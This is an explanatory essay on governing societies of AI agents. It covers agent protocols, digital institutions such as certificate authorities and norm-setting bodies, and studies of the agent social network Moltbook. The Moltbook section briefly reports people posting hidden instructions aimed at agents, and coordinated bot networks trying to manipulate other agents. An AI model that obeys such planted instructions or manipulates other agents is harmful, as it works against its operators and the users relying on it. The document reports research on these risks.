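Bădică and colleagues expect robust agent societies to combine formally stated principles with the flexible reasoning of language models. On the parts platform, the rules on fees and shipping deadlines could be stated formally, because a clock and a payment record settle most cases. The norm against false descriptions could be written in ordinary language, with a panel that rules on doubtful cases and publishes a list of its rulings.

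### What communication protocols provide

A norm about offers or promises can work only if agents recognise a message as an offer or a promise. FIPA-ACL, an older standard language for agents, labels each message with its purpose, such as "request". This leaves little doubt about the sender's intention, but it requires all agents to share a vocabulary and follow a strict protocol. According to *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, the FIPA standards have received little attention in recent years, and Bădică and colleagues call them a failed attempt at standardisation.

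Language-model agents can simply write to each other. To use outside services, many rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to find and use tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, runs the one an agent asks for and returns the result. The parts platform could use such a tool to refuse offers without a price. But MCP does not specify what a seller owes a buyer or what happens after a breach, so the platform has to supply those rules itself.

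Some classic systems put rules into artefacts, shared objects that keep a record several agents can see and use. An order on the parts platform could be an artefact that shows when the buyer paid and when the shipping deadline falls, and only the buyer could mark it as received. Bădică and colleagues note that the tools of language-model agents usually have no such lasting state. A builder who relies on tools therefore has to add a shared record, or the two agents may keep conflicting accounts of the same order.

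Agora, a newer proposal, lets language-model agents choose a protocol to suit the conversation. For instance, they could negotiate in ordinary language and then switch to fixed fields to confirm the price. In August 2025, Bădică and colleagues wrote that such proposals were at a very early stage and doubted that they would be widely accepted.

### Institutions that inform agents without commanding them

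An agent that knows the norms may still need help with an unclear case or an unfamiliar partner. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose digital institutions that would provide this help and leave the decision to the agent. Most are adapted from existing institutions.

Certificate authorities confirm the identity of websites and can revoke a site's certificate if it breaches security standards. They could also certify that an agent has certain capabilities or meets a standard of conduct. But they currently cannot check how an agent behaves, and the system would also need a way to confirm that the running agent still matches its certificate. An agent registry could record who is responsible for an agent and whether it has complied with norms. A reputation network would add the experience of the agent's trading partners.

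Hash registries hold digital fingerprints of known illegal images so that websites can recognise and block copies. The parts platform could similarly list the serial number of every pump that a customer has already bought. A buyer's agent could then catch some false descriptions before paying. The list would miss pumps sold elsewhere, and a dishonest seller could give a false number.

The most ambitious proposal is the Model Specification Institution, which would write and interpret norms for AI agents. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would produce a document setting out the norms, along with examples for training agents. Agents could also ask the institution for rulings while they work. A retailers' trade association, for example, could set up such an institution to stop its members' purchasing agents from giving in to political pressure over suppliers. If an official then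 urged a retailer to drop a supplier that had opposed the official's re-election, the retailer's agent could infer that it should refuse. If the official accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent could ask for a ruling. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want democratic procedures, rather than AI developers, to determine who sits on these bodies.

None of these institutions assigns trades, but each brings back some central control:

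| Institution | What it tells an agent | Control it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Whether another agent passed a check | It can shut out an agent by revoking its certificate, if members insist on certificates |
| Agent registry | Who is responsible for another agent | It controls entry, if registration is compulsory |
| Reputation network | How others rated a possible partner | It decides how to combine the ratings |
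| Hash registry | Whether an item is on a list | It decides what goes on the list |
| Model Specification Institution | Whether an act would be acceptable | It writes and interprets the norms |

An institution's control over its members depends on whether they can ignore it. Members can treat a voluntary certificate as advice, but if the payment system requires the certificate, they can't trade without it. Competition between institutions would limit their power, but it would also weaken enforcement. If sellers could choose between three panels with different definitions of "new", buyers might not agree on whom to boycott.

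Agents that rely on a shared institution also repeat its mistakes. Suppose eight onlookers judge a case independently, and each wrongly condemns an honest seller 10 per cent of the time. Five or more will do so in about one case in 2,300. If all eight instead rely on an institution that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, all eight will punish the honest seller in one case in a hundred. Independent judgement has less of an advantage if the onlookers run on the same model, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. Either way, sellers need a means of appeal.

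Developers can also reintroduce central infrastructure without planning to. A market whose agents enforce their own norms still depends on whoever runs its servers. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2012) includes a talk in which Amit Chopra complained that developers had built heavily centralised banking and social networks, although the purpose of these systems was to let independent people and organisations deal with one another.

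### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for language-model agents that opened in late January 2026, is a large working example. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), an agent registers with an API key, a code that identifies a program to a service, and linking the agent to a human operator was optional. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, vote on each other's posts and comments, and earn a score called karma.

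*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. A screenshot in the study shows over 2.8 million agents on the homepage, but far fewer took part.

Moltbook was meant to admit only agents, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in its interactions. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people bypassed the verification to run large spam campaigns and post hidden instructions aimed at agents. An API key identifies an account but cannot prove that a program wrote the post.

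People also set many of the rules that the agents follow. According to *When Agents Talk*, human operators write configuration files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some leave the agent more freedom than others. An agent that criticises a dangerous post may have recognised a norm of the submolt, or its operator may have told it to warn others about security risks.

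Some researchers nevertheless see signs of peer enforcement. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that, among posts urging other agents to do something, those with potentially risky instructions were more likely to attract replies that enforced norms. According to the summary in *Form Without Function* (2026), about 18 per cent of the 39,026 posts contained language urging action, and toxic replies were rare. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They concluded that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms across community boundaries.

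These results show that agents criticise each other without central direction, but they do not show that the criticism works, since its targets may ignore it. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* suggests examining records of what agents did and following the agents over time, which could show whether criticism stopped any of them from carrying out a risky instruction. The agents may also have brought these norms to Moltbook rather than developed them there, since the models' training text contains many online discussions in which people warn against bad advice.

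*Form Without Function* also cites a less encouraging study, in which Riegler and Gautam found coordinated networks of bots and attempts to manipulate other agents, and rated the platform's risk as "critical". This is compatible with the studies of replies, because members can reject many bad posts and still fail to stop an organised attack.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. A newcomer could therefore learn little about what the group accepts from the votes on an ordinary post.

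Control became more centralised within two months. Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Digital Today reported that new terms of service, introduced within days, made users fully responsible for what their agents did. A Meta executive quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* valued the platform as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

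Feng and colleagues studied a month of activity from before these changes, so their data do not show how agents behave under the new terms. The terms could make peer criticism more effective even if the agents ignore it, because an owner who is held responsible for an agent has a reason to read the complaints and rewrite its configuration files.
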